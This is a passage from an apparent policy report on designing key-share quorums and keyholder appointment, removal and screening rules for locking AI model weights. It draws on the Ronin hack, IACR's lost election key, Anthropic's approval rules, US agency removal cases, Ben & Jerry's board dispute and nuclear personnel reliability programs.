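A quorum that looks well spread can in practice belong to one organisation. The company Sky Mavis created Ronin, a blockchain (a shared ledger of transactions), for its online game Axie Infinity. Players used a "bridge" to move cryptocurrency between Ronin and the larger Ethereum network. To prevent malicious transfers, five of nine validators, the computers that approve transactions, had to sign every deposit or withdrawal (Fortune, 2022).

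On 23 March 2022, hackers stole 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital dollar, together worth roughly $600 million. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group. Ronin's *Back to Building*, a review of the incident, explains that Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine validators. The hackers tricked one employee, used that person's access to enter the company's systems, and took over all four.

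The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to Axie DAO, an organisation run by members of the game's community. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had asked Axie DAO to help it cope with a surge in users, and Axie DAO had let the company sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so anyone with access to Sky Mavis's systems could still get Axie DAO's signature.

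So the hackers had to break into only one company to reach a quorum of five. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user failed to withdraw 5,000 ether.

Ronin had set the threshold at five because it feared lockout. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), some validators had fallen behind the ledger or become stuck while catching up. After the theft, Ronin raised the threshold to eight of nine. That made theft harder, but any two faulty validators could then halt the bridge. If each validator had an independent 5 percent chance of being faulty, two or more would be faulty about 7 percent of the time.

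In the same alert, Ronin gave the "small validator set" as the root cause, and it later aimed for 21 validators within three months and eventually more than 100. This explanation is only partly convincing. Nine validators with separate owners would have been much harder to take over, and 21 would have been no safer if one company's systems could produce 11 signatures. Ronin also replaced all of Sky Mavis's old validators, which dealt with the machines the hackers had reached.

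The comparison with AI keyholders isn't exact, because validators sign automatically and the thieves were outsiders. But people with key shares also make temporary arrangements. A trustee who goes on holiday might let the company's security team approve requests, then forget to cancel the permission. Any such permission should expire by itself, and leadership's staff should never receive it.

### The cryptographers who lost a key

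The opposite failure happened to experts in cryptography. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election for directors and officers in October and November 2025. Turner, in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, reports that three trustees each held part of the key to the results, and that counting the votes required all three parts. IACR wanted to prevent any two trustees from working out the result or reading individual votes.

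Two trustees supplied their parts. The third, Moti Yung, had lost his, which IACR called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could recover the results, so the association cancelled the election and ran it again, this time requiring only two of the three trustees. Yung resigned as a trustee.

Under the old rule, losing one key was enough to nullify the election. The new rule tolerates one loss, but readers commenting on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, pointed out that it allows two trustees to do what IACR had wanted to prevent. The choice of Michel Abdalla to replace Yung makes this a little worse, because IACR (2025) lists him as the association's president in the minutes of its October board meeting. There is no sign that he did anything improper, but an organisation's leader is an odd choice to guard its ballots.

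One of Schneier's readers suggested requiring three out of five trustees instead, so that misuse still takes three people but two keys can be lost. If each trustee independently has a 10 percent chance of capture and a 5 percent chance of losing their key, the options compare as follows.

| Rule | Chance of capture | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
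| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

The figures for 3 of 3 and 2 of 3 match those in the nine-share example because a group that acts as a bloc is equivalent to one person. The table therefore also applies to constituencies. Requiring any four of five constituencies would carry less risk of both capture and lockout than requiring all three of three. A company that finds the lockout risk too high should look for more constituencies before it lowers the threshold.

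IACR lost about a month and had to ask its members to vote again. A company that lost the only key to its weights might have to repeat a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Keyholders should therefore prove regularly that they can still use their shares, for example by unlocking a test file, so that the company discovers a loss while the remaining keyholders can still replace the lost share.

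### Two approvals at Anthropic

Anthropic already requires two bodies to agree in some cases, although the rule applies to documents and not to keys. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers the policy, normally have the final say on the report. But if a major reason for a decision to go ahead is that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger, given the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

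A stricter quorum is sensible when a company defends a request by arguing that its competitors are doing the same thing. It can use that argument to justify almost anything, and the temptation to do so grows as competition increases.

If leadership had a 10 percent chance of capturing the trust and an independent 10 percent chance of capturing the board, it would have a 1 percent chance of capturing both. But the trust elects a majority of the board. If capturing the trust gave leadership a 50 percent chance of capturing the board too, the chance of capturing both would be 5 percent. Trustees and directors still face different pressures, since trustees own no shares, and the difference matters more now that Anthropic is a listed company. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on 19 November.

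Leadership also has a large say in whether the two bodies vote at all. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the rule as covering decisions "partly based" on a comparison with other companies. Under the narrower July 2026 version, a decision needs approval from both bodies only if the comparison played a major role in it. If the comparison played a partial role, the report only has to discuss competitors. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about what the policy means.

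The board also need only consult the trust before changing the policy, so in principle it could abolish the trust's vote. The trust could respond by replacing the directors it elects, but that takes time. The reports don't accompany each release, so a model may already be in use when the two bodies consider it.

It isn't clear whether the rule has ever applied. Sharma suggests that investors ask how management, the board and the trust would resolve a disagreement. With key shares, the model would stay locked until both bodies agreed. Under the present rule, the outcome depends on whether staff wait for the approvals.

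### Different quorums for different acts

Anthropic's policy distinguishes between proceeding and asking questions. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report on its own, and the company needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The same principle suits key shares. A small quorum can authorize acts that are easy to reverse, but acts that could do lasting harm need a large one. ICANN similarly requires three officers for routine signing but five holders of key shares for recovery.

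With the nine shares of the example, a company might choose these quorums.

| Act | Quorum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more information or an independent test | Two keyholders from any one group | A needless question costs little |
| Renew access to an approved model | Any 5 of 9 | Lockout would interrupt a service that has passed its safety process |
| Unlock a version without safeguards | Two from every group | Misuse could be irreversible, and most legitimate uses can wait |
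| Issue new shares or change a quorum | Two from every group, after public notice | Anyone who can change the rules can get around them |

The quorum for changing the rules should be at least as strict as the strictest quorum it can change. Suppose a company required two keyholders from every group to unlock the dangerous version, but let any five keyholders issue new shares for it. A leader who had captured two groups could issue the third group's shares to friends. If the key is built in parts, one for each group, the leader can't do this unless someone has kept a copy of the third group's part, so the setup ceremony has to include destroying any such copies.

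Keyholders would also benefit from a power to stop a model, since they may learn of misuse after they have unlocked it. There is no cryptographic way to revoke a key that someone has already used. The company can instead make access expire every few weeks, so that keyholders can end it by declining to renew, which takes five refusals under a 5-of-9 rule. A faster stop would need hardware that shuts the model down when any one group signs an order. Each shutdown could be limited to perhaps a week so that the group can't use it to force concessions from the company.

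### Which constituencies are really separate

All these figures depend on the groups being separate, and their names are little evidence of that. An assessor can check by listing, for every share, each person or organisation that could appoint or remove its holder, sign in the holder's place, or control the holder's device. The useful number is the fewest of these people or organisations that leadership would have to control to reach a quorum. At Ronin, this number was one, although the quorum was five.

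The same exercise would reduce the number of constituencies at most AI companies. The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the OpenAI company overlap so heavily that they should count as one constituency. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder controls both the board and the staff, so any constituency separate from the founder would have to come from outside the company.

Anthropic's trustees, directors and employees have too much influence over one another to count as three separate groups. It would be safer to count directors and trustees as one group, employees as another and an outside custodian as a third. Adding an evaluation organization and an endowed foundation could bring the total to five, which would allow a rule that any four must approve a request. But two nonprofits that get most of their money from the same donor would count as one, and so would two custodians that view requests through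 the same company's software, as Bybit's signers did.

Some groups are formally separate but would give way under pressure from the same event. An assessor could consider a few plausible crises, such as a rival's sudden lead or a threat by most of the staff to resign, as at OpenAI in 2023, and ask which groups would probably change their minds in each. If two groups would give way in most of the crises, the company shouldn't rely on both to reach its quorum.

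Adding constituencies also means more keyholders to protect from spies and more who must act on each request. Five groups of three make fifteen keyholders, and eight would have to act if the rule required two from each of any four groups. A company could reserve that arrangement for the version without safeguards and use a smaller one for everyday access.

The list of who controls each share needs regular updating, because a temporary permission like Axie DAO's can let one group control another's share without anyone noticing.

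## Appointing, reappointing and removing keyholders

A quorum's independence depends on who the keyholders are, and leadership can change them without changing how many must agree. It could dismiss a keyholder who refuses a request, or wait for terms to end and influence the choice of replacements. The rules on appointment and removal determine how quickly either method would work and who could stop it.

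The best-developed rules of this kind come from independent agencies in the United States. Congress gave bodies such as the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, several members with fixed, staggered terms, and allowed the president to remove them only for good cause. Presidents mostly accepted these limits for decades, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed dozens of protected officials since his second term began.

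### Nomination and confirmation

Whoever nominates candidates controls who can be chosen. A chief executive with this power could put forward a single friendly candidate, or three friendly ones to make the selection look competitive. Nominations should therefore come from the constituency the keyholder will represent, or from an outside search body.

Letting leadership confirm candidates can do almost as much damage as letting it choose them. Suppose an outside body makes the nominations, and one in ten of its candidates would do whatever leadership wanted. If leadership has no say, the chance that such a person gets the seat is 10 percent. If leadership can recognise these people and may reject two candidates for each vacancy, it needs only one of the first three to be compliant, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. With unlimited rejections, leadership can keep rejecting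 candidates until a compliant one is nominated.

A confirming body can also keep a seat empty by doing nothing. The Congressional Research Service points out that if an agency needs a minimum number of members to act, the Senate could stop it from acting by withholding approval of nominees. For keyholders, the equivalent would be a lockout, with too few keyholders in place to unlock the weights. It would be better for a different constituency to confirm candidates, with a deadline after which a candidate takes the seat automatically.

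### How long a takeover takes

Staggered terms slow down anyone who wants to fill a panel with allies. If all the terms end together, whoever fills the vacancies can choose a majority at once. If one term ends each year, someone who fills every vacancy needs three years to choose a majority of a five-seat panel and four years for a seven-seat panel.

The Federal Reserve's board has seven members with 14-year terms, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026), so one term ends every two years. For key shares, the relevant number is the quorum, which may be more than a majority.

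| Panel | Seats needed for control | Terms that end | Time to fill them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five seats, majority vote | 3 | One a year | 3 years |
| Seven seats, 4-of-7 quorum | 4 | One a year | 4 years |
| Seven seats, 5-of-7 quorum | 5 | One a year | 5 years |
| Federal Reserve board | 4 | One every two years | 8 years |

These times assume that everyone serves a full term. If each member of the seven-seat panel has a 10 percent chance of resigning in any year, the four whose original terms are still running after three years each have a 73 percent chance of remaining on it. On average 2.9 of them are left, and the person filling vacancies has chosen the other 4.1, a majority. Leadership could speed this up by offering keyholders attractive jobs, which is a good reason to bar outside keyholders from working for the company for a couple of years after they leave the panel.

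Staggering terms doesn't help with the first group of keyholders, since someone has to appoint them all at once. Some of their terms must also be much shorter than others, which would let leadership give its favourites the longest ones. Drawing lots for the initial terms would prevent this.

### Renewal

A keyholder who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Short renewable terms are particularly risky because leadership can remove a keyholder without giving a reason, by not renewing their term. Anthropic's trustees, for example, serve one-year terms, although their fellow trustees decide whether to reappoint them.

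A single long term avoids this, but it loses experienced people and keeps poor appointees in place for longer. The tradeoff seems worthwhile for keyholders, because the job is narrow enough to learn in a few months and a departing keyholder could train the next one. Seven-year terms would suit a panel of seven, with one seat changing hands each year.

The agreement should also settle what happens if nobody has chosen a successor when a term ends. If the old keyholder can stay indefinitely, leadership may delay the search to keep someone friendly. Limiting the extension to 90 days would leave time for a late appointment without giving leadership a reason to delay.

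### Removal only for cause

In 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner whose policies he disliked. As the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* explains, the Supreme Court ruled two years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, that Congress could protect such officials from removal except for misconduct or neglect of duty. That decision supported the independence of many agencies for the next 90 years.

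Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it. The president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will.

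This ruling is about the president's constitutional powers and doesn't prevent a private company from promising to keep a keyholder in place. But a keyholder's protection depends on whoever can amend the company's charter or the custody agreement, just as the commissioners' protection depended on people outside the agency continuing to uphold it.

The Federal Reserve fared better in a case decided on the same day. In August 2025, Trump had announced the removal of Lisa Cook, a governor whose term runs to 2038, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before joining the board. Cook denies it and argues that Trump wants to force the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the five-to-four ruling in Cook's favour:

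- Courts can review whether the president really had cause.
- The president must give a governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them.
- A court can keep the governor in office while the case continues.
- The Federal Reserve's protection is constitutional because of the special history of central banking in the United States.

The government argued that the president alone could judge what counted as cause for removing a Federal Reserve governor. Chief Justice Roberts replied that this would give governors no more protection than "at-will employment", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026).

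The Court didn't decide whether the allegation against Cook would be sufficient cause for removal. It said only that the answer depends partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. The district court had thought that conduct before taking office couldn't count by itself. This uncertainty matters for keyholders because a leader who wants to remove one can search their past for something embarrassing. A custody agreement should list the grounds for removal and count past conduct only if the keyholder concealed it when applying. It should also state that an honest decision on a request is never a ground for removal, even if it turns out to be wrong.

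### Who decides on removal

A right to a hearing gives little protection if the accuser chooses the judges. On 9 October 2026, Trump created a "committee of inquiry" to question Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve (Rugaber, 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*). Its three members are Trump's top economic adviser, his choice for labor secretary, and an official he appointed to lead another agency.

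Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook declined to appear at the White House hearing, although the White House had warned that the committee might draw adverse conclusions from her absence. Her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). She was still in office in late November, and Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gave the hearing date as 14 December.

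An AI company should leave the decision to remove a keyholder to arbitrators whom neither side picks. The other keyholders could bring a complaint, but if they also decided it, a captured majority could expel the rest.

It also matters whether keyholders keep their posts while they challenge a dismissal. The Supreme Court allowed the government to keep Slaughter out of office during her challenge, but let Cook stay. A keyholder who wins their case after a year out of the post can't undo an unlocking that happened in the meantime. Key shares give keyholders some protection, because a dismissed keyholder still has the share, while a dismissed official loses their office and passwords immediately. Leadership can't create a working replacement share without a quorum's help, unless someone has kept a copy of the whole key.

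### When practice departs from the law

Legal protection can also fail because nobody enforces it, and a rule that only requires notice may do no more than delay a removal. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law required. Eight of them sued. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could have given proper notice and dismissed them again.

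Central banks provide evidence from many more countries. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compared the laws governing 72 central banks with how often their governors changed. In industrial countries, greater legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made no apparent difference, but inflation was higher where governors changed frequently. Argentina's law gave its governor a four-year term, yet governors lasted only about a year on average, because by custom they resigned when the government or finance minister changed.

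Central bank governors can also lose their jobs because of high inflation, so the link between turnover and inflation doesn't prove that political control caused the inflation. A long tenure doesn't prove independence either, because a governor who always obeys the government may last for decades. Turnover is still a useful warning sign. On a seven-seat panel with staggered seven-year terms, one keyholder should leave each year. If three leave within a year, an assessor should interview them privately and ask whether anyone encouraged them to go or expected them to provide a resignation letter in advance.

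### New eligibility rules at Ben & Jerry's

An owner can sometimes remove protected overseers by changing who is eligible to serve. Unilever's 2000 merger agreement with Ben & Jerry's let Unilever appoint only one director, while the independent directors chose their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked in writing. Unilever's former chief counsel said of the arrangement's permanence, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief by the side suing the owners.

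FoodBev reported that in November 2025, after an investigation by outside advisers, the owners of Ben & Jerry's announced that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, "no longer meets the criteria" to serve. The independent directors unanimously refused to remove her, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026).

In December, a week after the spin-off to Magnum, Ben & Jerry's (2025) announced the retroactive nine-year term limit, calling such limits standard good practice. Because directors came up for re-election every year, the company could declare the three longest-serving ones ineligible for 2026 instead of asking the board to remove them. BNN Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry’s ousts board chair Mittal* (2025) reported that Mittal, a director since 2007, had said that month that she had no plans to resign under pressure.

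By 23 January, six of the eight directors had gone. The remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). In August, the company selected three new independent directors. Wells-Spackman (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch* that co-founder Ben Cohen considers these appointments improper, while the company maintains they follow the merger agreement.

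The owners may have had legitimate complaints. Term limits are common, and Mittal had served for 18 years. Magnum also accuses her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behaviour (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Mittal is suing both companies for defamation. But the agreement already provided a way to remove a director, and the people entitled to use it had declined to do so.

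The courts have given the former directors limited help so far. On 21 August 2026, a federal judge ruled that the independent directors' powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (quoted in Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*), even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new eligibility requirements, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

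A custody agreement needs to protect keyholders from new rules as well as from dismissal. Each keyholder should also have a personal right to enforce the agreement in court, because a right that belongs to the company is useless when the dispute is with the company's leadership.

### Pay and vacancies

Leadership could use pay to reward agreeable keyholders or pressure difficult ones. The US Constitution forbids cutting a sitting federal judge's salary, but a keyholder also needs protection from selective raises. The company could fix the fee before appointment, increase it only with inflation, and deposit the full amount with an outside agent. Seven keyholders paid $100,000 a year for seven years would cost $4.9 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

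Ben & Jerry's separate charitable foundation illustrates the danger of yearly funding. After an audit reported weak financial controls, Ben & Jerry's and Magnum made further money conditional on governance changes, including term limits for the foundation's trustees. The trustees declined. The audit's concerns may have been valid, but an organisation that depends on next year's payment can't easily dispute its funder's conditions. Keyholders should also have a fund for legal costs, or leadership could win a removal dispute by outspending them.

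Leadership could also exploit vacancies by leaving seats empty until the remaining keyholders are desperate for help, then offering supposedly temporary replacements. Choosing alternates in advance, by the same process used for keyholders, would prevent this. An alternate should serve only the rest of the former keyholder's term, because starting a new term would disrupt the staggered schedule.

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's were supposed to choose their own successors, but once they had all left, nobody remained to do so. A custody agreement should name an outside body to fill the seats if the whole panel leaves. Mass resignation would also be more dangerous for keyholders than for directors, because if six of seven keyholders destroyed their key shares on leaving a 4-of-7 scheme, nobody could recover the key. Each departing keyholder should leave a sealed share with an outside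 custodian until the replacement has a working one. The custodian shouldn't be able to open it alone, and should never hold enough sealed shares to reach a quorum.

### Whether appointment or removal matters more

Presidents appoint Supreme Court justices for life and can't dismiss them, so the effects of appointment can be studied separately from those of removal. In *Supreme Court Justices' Loyalty to the President* (2016), Epstein and Posner examined votes from the 1937 to 2014 terms. Justices voted for the government more often while the president who appointed them was in office than under later presidents. The difference persisted even when the later president belonged to the same party, and it was much larger for Democratic appointees than for Republican ones.

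The obvious explanation is gratitude, but presidents may also choose people who agree with them about the disputes of the time, and those disputes change. Either explanation is a problem for a company that lets its chief executive appoint keyholders and relies on job security to make them independent.

Appointing someone doesn't guarantee their obedience, though. Trump wanted lower interest rates and appointed Kevin Warsh to chair the Federal Reserve in 2026, but the Fed raised rates that September, as Rugaber reported.

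Removal seems a more dangerous power than appointment if the same person can also fill the vacancies. Appointment alone shifts a panel's balance one seat at a time, and staggered terms can spread the shift over years. Ben & Jerry's owners originally had the right to choose only one director, yet the independent directors were gone within six weeks of the new rules. If a company insists on giving leadership some influence, letting it comment on candidates would be safer than giving it any part in removals.

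### A panel that answers to nobody

Strong protection against removal also protects a keyholder who is careless, seriously ill or working for a foreign state. A panel that chooses its own successors can gradually fill with people who think alike. The law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino that Ben & Jerry's independent directors "could do whatever they wanted", however much it cost Unilever. Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value in the months after the directors' 2021 decision on Israeli-controlled territories. Other factors could have contributed to the fall, but even a small part of it would be a large cost for a few unelected people to impose.

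Fried's preferred remedy is to let investors remove the overseers. Applied to keyholders, this would leave them weakest when a dangerous request was most profitable, as with Anthropic's trust. A narrow veto, a single term and published rules limit the harm an unreasonable panel can do without making it afraid of investors. Barring keyholders from choosing their successors would also help.

A company can still act quickly against a compromised keyholder by separating suspension from replacement. Suspension means that the other keyholders refuse to combine their shares with the suspect one. This gives leadership no extra help in unlocking a model, because it still needs four willing people under a 4-of-7 scheme. Leadership benefits only if it can lower the quorum or substitute an ally. (Suspension is riskier under rules that treat silence as consent, so those rules should count a suspended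 keyholder as objecting.)

Suspending one person also adds little risk of lockout. If each keyholder has an independent 5 percent chance of being unavailable, the chance that fewer than four of seven can act is about 0.02 percent. With one suspended, four of the remaining six must act, and the chance of lockout rises to about 0.2 percent. Suspension can therefore be fast and need little evidence, while permanent removal takes longer and needs proof. If the keyholder was a spy, the others should issue a new set of shares and destroy their old ones, so that the stolen share can't be combined with any other.

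### A model set of terms

These terms are for seven keyholders, any four of whom can unlock the model. If leadership secretly controlled every nomination from now on, it would need about four years to choose four keyholders, provided no original keyholder left early.

| Choice | Proposed term |
|---|---|
| Nomination | Each constituency nominates for its own seats, and an outside search body for the rest. Leadership may submit facts about candidates but not names. |
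| Confirmation | A different constituency may reject one candidate per vacancy, with written reasons. A candidate takes the seat after 60 days without an objection. |
| Length of term | Seven years, with one term ending each year. The first keyholders draw lots for terms of one to seven years. |
| Renewal | None. A keyholder may stay for up to 90 days if the successor is late, and outside keyholders may not work for the company for two years afterwards. |
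| Grounds for removal | Misusing or carelessly losing a share, hiding a conflict of interest, repeatedly failing to respond, incapacity, or a serious crime that bears on the role. An honest decision on a request never counts. |
| Decision on removal | Three arbitrators appointed by an outside body decide within 60 days, after notice and a hearing. The keyholder stays in place unless suspended. |
| Suspension | Any two other keyholders, or an outside security auditor, may suspend a keyholder immediately for up to 30 days. The quorum stays at four and nobody uses a substitute share. Only the arbitrators can extend it. |
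| Pay | A fixed fee that rises only with inflation, deposited in advance with an outside agent, plus a fund for legal costs. |
| Vacancies | An alternate chosen in advance takes over within 14 days for the rest of the term. An outside body refills the panel if no alternates remain. |
| Changes to the terms | Changes need the consent of every constituency and six months' public notice. New qualifications, conduct rules and term limits apply only to later appointees. |

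## Screening keyholders and monitoring their reliability

Secure terms of office protect unreliable keyholders too, so a company needs to screen out people whom a spy or blackmailer could control, and to notice when a reliable keyholder later falls ill, runs into debt or is threatened. The US military has dealt with the same problem in its nuclear forces for decades, using a rule that nobody works alone and a program that screens and monitors personnel.

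### The two-person rule

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires at least two authorised people to be present for any task in a "no-lone zone", an area where someone could tamper with a nuclear weapon or a critical component. Each person must have passed reliability screening, know the safety rules for the task, and be able to detect promptly if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. They must then stop it and report it. The military also keeps launch codes under two-person control.

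A violation occurs as soon as one person has the opportunity to tamper alone, even if they touch nothing. Team members may lose sight of each other briefly if neither could do any harm in that time. An emergency that threatens people or the weapon's security can justify an exception, but an exercise can't.

The rule also bars two people who are still waiting for full certification from forming a team. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) excludes from these teams anyone with access to a category of secrets that includes ways to bypass a weapon's protections. An AI company should likewise avoid giving key shares to the engineers who built the system that secures the weights.

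A quorum is stricter than the two-person rule in one respect, because the mathematics prevents a keyholder from acting alone, even if they ignore the rules. But keyholders who approve requests from separate homes can't watch one another, so they lose the protection of a competent witness.

### The Personnel Reliability Program

Everyone on a two-person team must belong to the Personnel Reliability Program. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022) divides positions into "controlled" ones, such as guards, and "critical" ones, which include missile crews and anyone else who could cause a launch.

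Screening for a critical nuclear weapons position starts with a background investigation for a Top Secret clearance, normally completed within the past five years. Medical staff then review the candidate's health records, and the military tests the candidate for drugs. A certifying official reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) adds that some people in nuclear command and control also face random polygraph tests. Candidates must show sound judgment, emotional stability, allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

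The certifying official is a superior who has enough personal contact with the person to keep evaluating their behaviour on and off duty after they start. People in the program agree to let officials see their medical, police, employment and credit records, and investigators repeat the background check every five years. Everyone must report anything about themselves or a colleague that might affect reliability.

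If a problem arises, the certifying official can suspend someone for up to three months and extend the suspension to a year. Permanent removal, called decertification, takes longer. The official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior official then reviews the decision. Some findings make removal mandatory, including severe drug addiction, the loss of a security clearance, and the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person.

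### What the removal figures show

The program decertified about 66,000 people from 1975 to 1990, according to *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991).

| Year | People in the program | Decertified | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
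| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of removals, more than any other cause. Abrams attributes most of the fall in the rate to drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy, which the military introduced in 1981. That seems plausible. A lower rate could also mean that supervisors were catching fewer problems, but Abrams found no evidence that they had become lax.

Abrams also concludes that at least 1,900 unstable people were working with nuclear weapons at any one time, but the figures don't establish this. They count people the program removed, some for poor attitude, and don't show how many unreliable people it missed. Removal counts can also overstate unreliability. *Personnel Security Assurance Program*, a profile of a related Energy Department scheme from 1992 to 2000, found that generally less than 5 percent of each year's removals raised doubts about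 loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most removals were administrative, such as retirements and paperwork delays.

Between January 1989 and January 1990, a guard at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State killed himself on duty, and three other men who had served there killed seven people between them. All four had been certified under the Personnel Reliability Program. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by Congress's audit agency, reports that colleagues had heard the guard talk about suicide but thought he was joking. Colleagues of one of the killers knew that he drank heavily, carried an unauthorised handgun and talked about having no problem with killing, but his supervisors never heard about it. A senior official told GAO that reports from peers were "rarely a factor" in alerting supervisors to problems.

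It's hard to tell how effective the program is. According to Abrams, Britain used no special screening for its nuclear personnel at the time. No country, including Britain, is known to have had an unauthorised launch. Technical safeguards are probably part of the reason. Even with a valid code, it took four officers in two separate control centres to launch American land-based missiles, and another centre could block the launch.

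### Exam cheating at Malmstrom

Peer reporting failed again at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, on a much larger scale. In January 2014, the Air Force disclosed that missile officers there had been sharing answers to monthly proficiency tests. Missile crews hold critical positions, so these officers had all passed the screening.

The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (March 2014) reported that the investigation had implicated 100 officers at a base with about 200 missile officers. Investigators had reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79, and found signs of cheating from November 2011 to November 2013. Investigators discovered the cheating only because a separate drug investigation led them to search some officers' phones. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that five of the 79 knew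 about the cheating but neither took part nor reported it.

If each of the 79 had had even a 5 percent chance of speaking up, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been less than 2 percent. Most of them would have incriminated themselves by speaking up, and keyholders who have cut corners together would have the same reason to keep quiet.

Commanders had made the problem worse. The pass mark was 90 percent, but some commanders used the scores alone to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100. The general in charge said none of them had needed help to pass. The investigation concluded that no commander had known about the specific cheating. But Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* describes a survey of missile officers in which 60.2 percent agreed at least to some extent that squadron leaders knew of improper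 behaviour.

The Air Force exam-cheating scandal shows that people can pass a demanding screening and still break rules together for two years. Cheating on an exam is very different from helping someone launch a missile, and the Air Force maintained that the weapons were never at risk. The scandal also left the base short of crews. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Global Strike Command taking aggressive action to address crew force*, officers who kept their certification went from eight launch-centre shifts a month to ten, and staff from elsewhere filled in.

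### Reliable to whom?

The program's main limitation as a model for keyholders is that it makes subordinates reliable to the people above them, and better reporting would not change that. The Department of Defense names the president as the sole authority for using nuclear weapons, and its definition of unauthorised use includes any nuclear detonation "not authorized by the President". A detonation that the president ordered would not count, however reckless the order. The two-person rule stops an officer from acting alone, but the president doesn't need a second person's agreement and doesn't go through the screening.

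There are good reasons for this arrangement. Voters choose the president, and few people would want two lieutenants to decide whether the country goes to war. Deterrence also depends on an enemy believing that crews will carry out orders quickly. Neither reason applies well to an AI company, because its chief executive is not elected and a request from them for a model without safeguards can wait.

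Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles in 1973 when he asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force took him out of training and later discharged him for failing to show acceptable leadership qualities. A board ruled that a launch officer didn't need to know whether the order was lawful.

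The Air Force could reasonably worry that a crew member with doubts might hesitate at a critical moment. But Hering was asking what safeguards existed, and a judging keyholder should ask the same. Even a procedural keyholder needs to know whether the rules allow the chief executive to make the request.

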